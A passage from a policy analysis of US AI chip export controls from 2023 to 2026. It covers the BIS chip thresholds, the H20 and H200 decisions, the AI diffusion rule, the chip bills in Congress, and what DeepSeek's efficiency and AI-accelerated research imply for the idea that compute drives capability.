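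METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying research at Anthropic, with access to internal data and about 15 staff interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Its estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

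If METR is right, more research labor can speed up progress at a frontier laboratory, contrary to the most pessimistic reading of Whitfill and Wu's second version. This doesn't settle the value of σ, though, because Anthropic's total compute was also growing quickly. Progress also doesn't yet seem able to keep accelerating without more chips or people. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require each one-point gain on an index of AI capability to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 percent since coding agents launched, and they think that figure is rising.

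### When chips supply the researchers

In 2022, a government that restricted a rival's chips left its supply of researchers alone. With AI agents this is no longer quite true. Whitfill and Wu describe what happens if an AI can fully replace a human researcher:

L = H + A × K / c

Here H is the number of human researchers, K is the compute set aside to run AI researchers, A is the quality of the algorithms, and c is the compute that one AI researcher would need at A = 1. If a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run 9,000 AI researchers lost nine-tenths of its chips, its research labor would fall from 10,000 to 1,900. A laboratory without AI researchers would keep its whole research staff after the same cut, but would have fewer chips for their experiments.

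Chip controls would therefore restrict research labor as well as compute, and more completely than any visa rule could. They would hurt most in a country with many good researchers and few chips, because its human workforce would keep shrinking relative to the research labor available to its rivals. Its laboratories could get around this only by renting agents that run on someone else's chips. The United States, which has more chips than any other country, could in principle use agents to replace some of the foreign researchers it turns away.

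But it is still an assumption that agents can fully replace human researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats AI research as a set of tasks that depend on each other, some of which only humans can do. As agents take over the others, the remaining human tasks increasingly limit the pace of the research. Cunningham and colleagues mention "taste", a researcher's sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, as something agents may lack. If agents do lack it, the people who have it become more valuable as the supply of chips grows, and a country that keeps them out can't easily replace them with agents.

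## How the chip controls changed from 2023 to 2026

Gaps in the chip controls matter more as AI agents become able to do more research. The October 2022 rule had several gaps, and over the next 27 months the Biden administration issued three rounds of rules to close them. The last round would have rationed AI chips for most of the world. The Trump administration dropped that last round in May 2025, and by the end of the year it had decided to let China buy a chip with three times the A100's processing score. By December 2026 Congress was close to writing some of the controls into law, which would stop a president from relaxing them alone.

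### The new test for chips

Nvidia had kept the A800 and H800 outside the 2022 rule by slowing their connections to other chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) ended this by making a processing score of 4,800 enough on its own to bring a chip under the controls. BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the transfer rate as a parameter, but the new thresholds do not include it.

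If BIS had limited only the processing score, a designer could have split one powerful chip into several small ones, each below the limit, and the buyer could have joined them together. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only area made with an advanced process.

| Treatment for China | Processing score | Performance density |
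|---|---|---|
| Licence, with refusal presumed | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Licence, with refusal presumed | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Licence, or advance notice to BIS | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Licence, or advance notice to BIS | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The last three rows apply only to chips designed or marketed for data centers, which spares most gaming cards.

The H800 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and its area is 814 square millimetres:

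989 × 16 = 15,824

15,824 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

Its score is more than three times the limit, so Nvidia could no longer sell it in China without a licence. The company then designed the H20, which uses the same large piece of silicon but does only 148 trillion operations per second:

148 × 16 = 2,368

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

Nvidia built the H20, as it had built the A800, to fit the regulation. The H20 falls outside every row of the table, with a score 32 points below the 2,400 line and a density just under 3.2.

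Buyers gave up much more with the H20 than with the H800. A developer would need almost seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H800, which makes the H20 a poor chip for training large models. It is much better at running them. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and the H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. For a model the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, memory speed would limit an H20 to about 57 tokens per second for a single user and an H100 to about 48. The H100's faster arithmetic matters more when a company serves many users at once. BIS had based its thresholds on arithmetic speed and left out memory speed, while a large share of AI work was moving to tasks that depend on memory.

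### Chinese companies abroad, and the memory beside the chip

The 2022 rule had let a Chinese company buy A100s for a data center in Singapore. From November 2023, a seller needed a license to supply such chips to any company with its headquarters or parent company in China, wherever the chips went. BIS also extended the license requirement to more than 40 other countries, mostly to stop them from passing chips on. It presumed approval for sales to these countries unless the buyer belonged to a company from China or another arms-embargoed country.

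BIS was more open about AI in explaining the rule than it had been a year earlier. It wrote that China wanted to use advanced chips to develop AI models and so surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. One commenter objected that Chinese weapons mainly use older chips made in China, which the controls hardly affect. BIS conceded that this was true of some weapons, but said advanced chips were critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help design other arms. Another commenter pointed out that the controls had significantly helped China's own suppliers. BIS replied that it had tried to restrict goods that China needed but did not make, and would adjust the controls as that changed.

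In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) required licences for high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. The rule covered stacks with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which included every stack then in production. Only three companies make this memory in large quantities: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Huawei could design a fast processor and find a Chinese factory to make it, but without good memory the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data.

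The rule applied only to memory sold separately. Memory already attached to a processor came under the chip thresholds instead, so Nvidia could keep selling H20s with 96 gigabytes of memory each. The United States was making it harder for China to build its own AI chips but still letting China buy a weakened American chip.

### The AI diffusion rule

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the most ambitious use of compute as a lever. It set out how many chips nearly every country could have, whereas earlier rules had tried to keep chips away from China and a few other countries.

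| Group | Examples | Access to AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | Japan, the United Kingdom, Taiwan | No national cap |
| Most other countries | India, Poland, Israel, Saudi Arabia | About 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, with more for approved companies |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran | Refusal presumed |

BIS set the caps in processing score, so a country could divide its allowance among any mixture of chips. The basic cap was 790 million points. An H100 scores the same as an H800:

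790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 50,000 chips

Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year needed no licence and did not count toward the cap. A company that met security standards could apply for a special status that would let it install up to about 320,000 H100s in a middle-group country by the end of 2027. Approved American cloud companies had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the allied group.

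These quantities make sense in terms of training. Suppose that someone wanted to use 10²⁶ FLOP, about 300 times as much as GPT-3. At 30 percent utilisation, 1,700 H100s would need more than six years:

10²⁶ ÷ (1,700 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.3) ≈ 2 × 10⁸ seconds

With 50,000 chips in one cluster, the job would take 78 days. The exemption for small orders allowed enough chips for a university or a hospital but far too few for a frontier laboratory. A country's full allowance was enough to train a frontier model, at least by the standards of early 2025, but only if the country put nearly all its chips into one project.

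BIS also used the rule to control AI models themselves for the first time. Exporting the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would need a licence, with exceptions for companies from the allied group. The weights are the model's parameters, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The control did not cover weights that developers had already published. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025), a cloud provider that rented out chips for training might be aiding a violation if its customer then exported the model without a licence, so it was supposed to ask about the customer's plans.

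The control on model weights wrote the scaling assumption into regulation. BIS had no agreed test of how dangerous a model was, so it used training compute as a proxy. Compute is a reasonable proxy at any given moment, but it becomes less accurate as algorithms become more efficient. A fixed threshold would have missed a growing number of capable models while catching others that were no longer remarkable.

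According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS said it aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving trustworthy buyers access to American models and large clusters of chips. The policy was now explicitly about frontier AI, whereas in 2022 officials had defended chip controls by pointing to nuclear weapons and missiles.

### Why the Trump administration dropped the rule

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and intended to rescind it. BIS argued that the requirements would stifle American innovation, burden companies, and insult dozens of friendly countries by giving them second-class status. Poland and Israel, for example, were in the middle group despite being close American partners. The rule also raised a commercial worry that countries limited in how many Nvidia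 chips they could buy might turn to Huawei.

The objection about diplomacy is strong, and BIS would have struggled to administer the caps because its small licensing branch would have had to keep running totals for more than 100 countries. But the rule's supporters were right that a ban on sales to China does little if Chinese companies can get the same chips through a neighbouring country. BIS also had nothing ready to replace the caps.

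The announcement also caused confusion about the older controls. The diffusion rule had moved the licence requirement for sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad to a different part of the regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026), so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, companies asked whether the requirement still applied. According to Greenberg Traurig, BIS confirmed more than a year later, in guidance issued on May 31, 2026, that sellers had needed these licences since November 2023 and still did.

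### From the H20 to the H200

The administration began by restricting sales to China. In April 2025, it told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence because Chinese buyers might use the chip in a supercomputer. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on chips it had made or ordered for China. In July, the government promised to grant licences after all, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales to China.

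Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, said on CNBC that the reversal was meant to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, while keeping the best ones back. But the Chinese government questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s between August and October 2025.

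In December 2025, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy a much better chip, the H200, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. The decision followed an October summit at which Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping had discussed chip purchases, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 computes as fast as the H800, which BIS had stopped Nvidia from selling to China two years earlier, and has faster memory.

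The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

| Chip | Processing score | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | Eligible for case-by-case review? |
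|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The limit of 21,000 is just above AMD's chip, much as the 2022 limit was just below the A100. But BIS had learned from the A800 and the H20, which Nvidia designed to fit just inside earlier limits. Only chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out could qualify, so Nvidia could not design another one to fit. The limits now also covered memory speed.

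The applicant also had to certify that sales to China would not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American customers. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment. Chinese buyers had to screen their customers, and the applicant had to list remote users from China and several other countries. Total sales of a product to China could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. If one million H200s were sold for American use, up to 500,000 could be sold to China, or a third of the combined total.

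Only exports from the United States qualified, so a chip made in Taiwan had to enter the United States before going to China. This let the laboratory test the chip and let the government collect its 25 percent as an import tariff, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

With this rule the administration returned to the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected in 2022. China could buy chips about a generation behind the best ones, in quantities tied to American purchases. BIS said the conditions were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, a much more modest goal than "as large of a lead as possible". BIS issued the rule without notice or public comment, under the same legal exemption it had used to impose the 2022 controls, which lets the executive loosen chip controls as quickly as it can tighten them.

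### What China bought

Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported in late February that no H200s had yet been sold to China. Some of the delay came from US licensing, which Nvidia said took more than half a year. Chinese officials and large technology companies were also hesitating over the H200 because the Chinese government wanted them to use domestic chips.

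According to a House committee's report, described in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips to companies with Chinese ties by May 11. That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Tencent could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000 and Baidu 43,000. The Defense Department has identified all three as having ties to the Chinese military.

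The approved chips would have had more computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle site. If Tencent's 150,000 were H200s, it could have matched the training compute of Grok 4 in about 130 days, again at 30 percent utilisation:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (150,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.3) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁷ seconds

Approval did not guarantee exports, however. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. Nvidia stopped the shipments altogether in November, although it still had approvals. The policy therefore shows what the administration was willing to sell, but so few chips were exported that it provides little evidence of what they would do for China.

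### Denying compute or selling it

The H200 decision divided people who agreed that China was a rival and that the United States should lead in AI. One side wanted to preserve that lead by denying China compute, while the other wanted to sell China compute and keep it dependent on American technology.

The case for selling chips to China starts with Huawei. In a letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted a press report that White House officials thought a Huawei system performed as well as one built with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The officials also expected Huawei to produce "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. If China can soon supply itself, a ban would cost American companies sales and give Huawei guaranteed customers, whose purchases would help fund its next designs. Developers also write software for a particular kind of chip, so those who use Nvidia's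 tools for years will find it expensive to switch.

Supporters of denying China the chips argue that computing power is useful to China now, whatever happens to Huawei later. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security advisor in Trump's first term, told a House hearing that the H200 would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Other witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that they too warned about giving it more advanced chips. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Meeks, two leading Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren, made a legal argument based on the 2018 export control law, which states that US policy is to restrict goods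 that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential.

The Select Committee also disputed the comparison with Huawei, which gets its results by linking a larger number of weaker chips. This works, but it uses up scarce chips faster, so a Huawei system can match Nvidia's without China being able to build nearly as many such systems.

Much of the disagreement is over whether American chips would replace Chinese ones or add to them. Suppose Chinese companies want three million AI chips in a year and Huawei can make one million. If Nvidia sells them another million, China's supply doubles, and Huawei still sells everything it makes. Huawei would start losing customers only after American sales passed two million. If Huawei could make all three million, each American chip sold would replace one of Huawei's, and a ban would hardly reduce China's computing power. So the more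 chips China can make itself, the stronger the argument for dependence becomes relative to the argument for denial.

The applications for 3.4 million chips suggest that demand was well above domestic supply, but they are imperfect evidence because sellers had an incentive to ask for more than they expected to get. A shortage would strengthen the case for denial, at least for now.

American chip sales can also make China dependent only if Beijing allows it. Chinese officials know that Lutnick said he wanted their developers addicted to American technology, and in April 2025 the United States showed that it could suddenly cut off the H20. A government that has seen this will want its companies to keep a domestic supplier in business even if the American chip is better, and Beijing has behaved roughly this way. The argument about software is stronger, because programmers' habits change slowly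 and don't depend on official approval.

In 2020, CSET had also favoured keeping China reliant on imported chips, but together with controls on chipmaking equipment. This combination is more defensible than selling chips while Chinese factories improve. Both sides in 2026 assumed that chips were the main US bargaining tool and argued over how many to release, with little discussion of the researchers who would use them.

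### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could still rent chips in data centers abroad, which customs officers could not stop because no controlled goods went to China. Rasser and Wolf had pointed out this gap in 2022, and TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* also describes it.

In November 2026, a scandal over ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed made this politically urgent. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. On November 16, BIS issued a rule on remote access. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centers serving companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and similar countries must now identify their end users. Sellers also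 face extra licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Tang says the rule took effect immediately, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says companies have 90 days.

The rule revives part of the diffusion framework but uses a short list of risky countries instead of a cap for each country. It will be harder to enforce than a ban on shipments because BIS has to rely on data centers to know who their customers are, and a Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary with a different name.

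Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the new rule that the proper restrictions were in place and no more were needed, but many members of Congress disagreed.

### Four bills in Congress

Members of Congress had been working on chip legislation since the H200 decision. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reports that his draft covered any chip at least as capable as the H20. The committee approved a version 42 to 2 in January 2026 despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call (2026).

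By November lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills, which Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) summarises. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) gives the terms negotiators had reached by early December.

| Bill | What it would do | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Agreed for the defense bill |
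| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips | Agreed for the defense bill |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment for China | Agreed for the defense bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department control Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centers | Passed the House; the AI Overwatch text has its own provision on remote access |

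The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say in the chip controls, which BIS has tightened and loosened since 2022 without a vote by lawmakers. The bill borrows its review process from foreign arms sales, where Congress can pass a resolution against a sale but the president can veto it. If chip licences work the same way, opponents would usually need two-thirds of both chambers to block one, so the review would mainly force the administration to defend its decisions in public. The bill's Blackwell ban would be a firmer limit, because the president could not waive it by changing a regulation. *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that the ban in the January version would last at least two years.

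A ban on Blackwell chips alone would not determine how much compute China gets. A B200 does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic as an H200, so a buyer who can get enough H200s can make up most of the difference, using more electricity and space. The number of chips matters more than the model, and under the bill that number would still depend on licences.

The Chip Security Act would use location tracking to target smuggling. Tracking could reveal that a shipment for Malaysia had ended up in Shenzhen, but not who was renting time on chips that had stayed in Malaysia. The Match Act targets China's ability to make its own chips. It would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls with American ones. Negotiators softened a proposed ban on servicing restricted machines, so companies such as ASML would instead need US permission to service them. ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue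 this year to come from China, which gives the Dutch government a reason to resist.

Supporters chose the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, because Congress has passed it every year for more than 50 years. Darrell West of Brookings said in Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that Trump wants the military spending in the bill and would have to sign almost anything attached to it. NSCAI's supporters never found a similar bill to which they could attach the green card exemption.

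The bills were heading for the defense bill before the scandal. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that three of them were due to join the Senate version, and quoted a Chinese embassy spokesperson who accused Washington of weaponising trade. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reported that the two companies were lobbying against the provisions in September. In 2025 Nvidia got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from that year's defense bill. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued for leaving the chip measures out again to protect the American industry.

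On December 3, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include three of the bills in the defense package. Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one they needed. House and Senate leaders had already accepted them and expected to release the full package within days. Both chambers still have to pass it and Trump has to sign it, so none of the four bills is law. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace that at least a couple of the measures had up to a 65 percent chance of passing.

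## DeepSeek and later tests of the scaling assumption

The bills before Congress rest on the scaling assumption, which holds that more compute keeps producing more capable AI and that a country denied chips will therefore fall behind. The first claim can be true without the second if a country short of chips finds other ways to keep up. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, seemed to have done so when it released its language model V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, the next month. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

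### What V3 cost

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) described training V3 on 2,048 H800s, an Nvidia chip that China could buy without a licence until October 2023.

| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text V3 can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
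| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The famous $5.6 million figure is only what it would have cost to rent the chips for one successful training run. DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the price of the cluster, which would be about $60 million if each chip cost $30,000. Cunningham and colleagues cite a tenth as the share of research compute that OpenAI used for final training runs in 2024. If DeepSeek's share was the same, its total compute bill would have been about $56 million.

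V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. With 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, the usual rule gives:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is consistent with the hours DeepSeek reported. At their 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed at most 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 2,664,000 hours, which puts utilisation at 35 percent, within the normal range. DeepSeek may have owned many more chips for experiments, but it didn't need hidden ones for this run.

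| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | About 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 |

The GPT-4 figure is one of Epoch AI's speculative estimates. The Llama figure is much more reliable because Meta published the model's size and training data. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat every other openly available model and performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although it scored lower on factual knowledge in English and slightly lower than Claude on engineering tasks.

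CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that training GPT-4 required about 25,000 GPUs, twelve times as many as DeepSeek used. But OpenAI is generally thought to have used A100s, and each of DeepSeek's H800s does about three times as much arithmetic as an A100. DeepSeek's cluster was therefore equivalent to about 6,500 A100s, which makes the hardware gap closer to four to one.

### How DeepSeek saved compute

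V3 is a "mixture of experts" model. Many of its layers contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and for each token the model scores them and uses only the few with the highest scores. Using all 671 billion parameters every time would have taken 18 times as much compute. Such models tend to send most tokens to a few experts, which overloads some chips while others sit idle. To prevent this, DeepSeek added a small adjustment to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowered the adjustment for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. The adjustment affects which experts the model uses but not how much weight it gives their outputs.

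DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which H800s can process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. It scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data traveled between them. The transfers therefore added almost no time, which largely made up for the H800's slow connections.

These savings depended on skilled people. In a 2025 study for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of researchers who had co-written DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. The United States had a chance to keep that quarter, and NSCAI's green cards might have helped. But no American visa policy could have stopped China from training the majority at home. An author list doesn't show who had the important ideas, so the American-trained minority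 may have mattered more or less than its share suggests.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thought chips mattered as well as talent. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, translated by ChinaTalk, he said that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Liang had an interest in seeing the controls lifted, but DeepSeek's engineering supports his claim. A company with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to work so hard to get around slow connections between chips.

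### Whether efficiency defeats chip controls

Many people concluded from V3 that a rival with good engineers can do without large numbers of chips. V3's twelvefold saving over Llama is the best evidence for this. The comparison with the leading American companies is weaker evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. Algorithmic efficiency had improved in the meantime, so some of V3's saving was to be expected. Amodei favours export controls and gave no exact figure, but if he was right, DeepSeek was ahead of the trend by much less than its $5.6 million figure suggested.

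The opposing argument is that efficiency makes each chip more valuable. If a new method lets every developer get three times as much out of a chip, a country with seven times as many chips as its rival still has seven times as much effective compute. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argued that the United States should pay less attention to individual models than to its advantage in total compute, which it could use to transform its economy.

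Which argument is right depends on what the United States wants. If it wants better models than China's, efficiency doesn't undermine chip controls as long as new methods reach both countries. If it wants to keep China from reaching a particular level of capability, such as the ability to design a certain weapon, each improvement in efficiency lets China get there with fewer chips, and therefore sooner.

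Supporters of the controls also replied that DeepSeek had bought its chips through a gap in the rules. That is true of the H800s, so V3 shows only what a good team could do with chips that BIS had failed to restrict. BIS closed that gap 14 months before V3 came out. But chips last for years, so the tighter rule could affect Chinese developers only gradually, as American companies moved to newer chips. The evidence from 2026 is therefore a better test than V3.

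### Reasoning models and the compute to run them

R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and gets a reward for the right ones. DeepSeek later put the cost of this extra training at $294,000, on top of the cost of training V3. OpenAI had released a similar model, o1, in September 2024, but DeepSeek published its method.

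Progress of this kind barely registers in the loss that the scaling papers tried to predict. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss before reinforcement learning, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from reasoning.

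These later stages also use compute. Epoch AI found that capabilities began improving faster around the time companies were using more compute to run models, doing more reinforcement learning and releasing reasoning models. All three changes happened within a few months, so the data can't show how much each contributed. Progress did not speed up on one test, WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Companies had not concentrated their reinforcement learning on tasks like that. The results support a broad claim that compute drives capability, but a formula based only on predicting text leaves out much of how it does so.

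Reasoning also changes what a shortage of chips does. V3 needs about 74 billion operations to produce a token, or 7.4 × 10¹⁴ for an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning. If 100 million people each asked one such question a day, DeepSeek would use as much compute as it had spent on training V3 in about 44 days:

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (7.4 × 10¹⁴ × 100 million) ≈ 44

A company with too few chips might train a good model but be unable to offer it to many people, or have to limit how long it reasons. This supports the case for denying China chips, including those like the H20 that are slow at training models but good at running them.

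### The falling price of a given ability

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests in mathematics, science and games had fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model needed about 30 cents per question to score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

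If the same 13-fold yearly trend applied in China, then with a seventh of its rival's compute budget it could run a given level of AI as widely as its rival could about nine months earlier, since 13^(9/12) ≈ 7. This evidence suggests that chip controls delay the wide use of any given ability by months rather than years.

Prices fall 13-fold a year on average, but the rate drops from 75-fold a year when a company first reaches a score to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium at first and then lose it to competition, in which case some of the early drop comes from lower profits rather than from a reduction in the compute required. Companies may also sell below cost. The delay could therefore be longer than nine months, especially for older abilities whose prices now fall more slowly.

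Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured efficiency without relying on prices. They trained small models with the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency improved about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. Their largest runs used about 330,000 times less compute than DeepSeek's V3, and their tests were fairly easy, so the figures may not hold for frontier models. But every method and data set they used was public, so developers in China could have made the same gains.

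### Faster progress in pretraining

In November 2026, OpenAI published how well 13 of its models predict unseen code before reinforcement learning. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the aim was to encourage developers to adopt loss as a shared measure for safety standards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and seven times as fast since then, by 0.156 a year.

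More compute alone is unlikely to explain this. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, for the loss to fall seven times as fast from the same level, the logarithm of compute has to grow seven times as fast. If OpenAI had been quadrupling its compute every year, it would have needed to multiply it by 4⁷, or about 16,000, every year from early 2026. Better methods must have contributed a great deal, unless OpenAI's compute had been growing much more slowly before.

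A forum user called gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the sudden drop in loss on OpenAI's chart is mostly delayed progress. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research all at once, using chips it already had. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured the loss, and OpenAI concedes that its test set was small. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as proof that pretraining still yields gains, but would like to see the loss plotted against training compute rather than time.

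The speedup is also missing from two broader indexes of capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Jared Kaplan, a co-author of the 2020 scaling paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, has also published his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he considers loss an excellent research tool but warns that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning.

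The new data don't include figures for compute, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from more chips. They also can't show whether denying China chips preserves a lead, because no Chinese company is on the chart. But if American companies are now finding better methods quickly and keeping them secret, they could pull ahead for a reason that has little to do with export controls. China could use those methods only after they became public or its own researchers rediscovered them.

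### Distillation

A developer can also save compute by training its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series to train V3 to reason. V3's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took 5,000 GPU hours, less than 0.2 percent of V3's training total, although this figure may leave out the compute the R1 model used to generate the examples.

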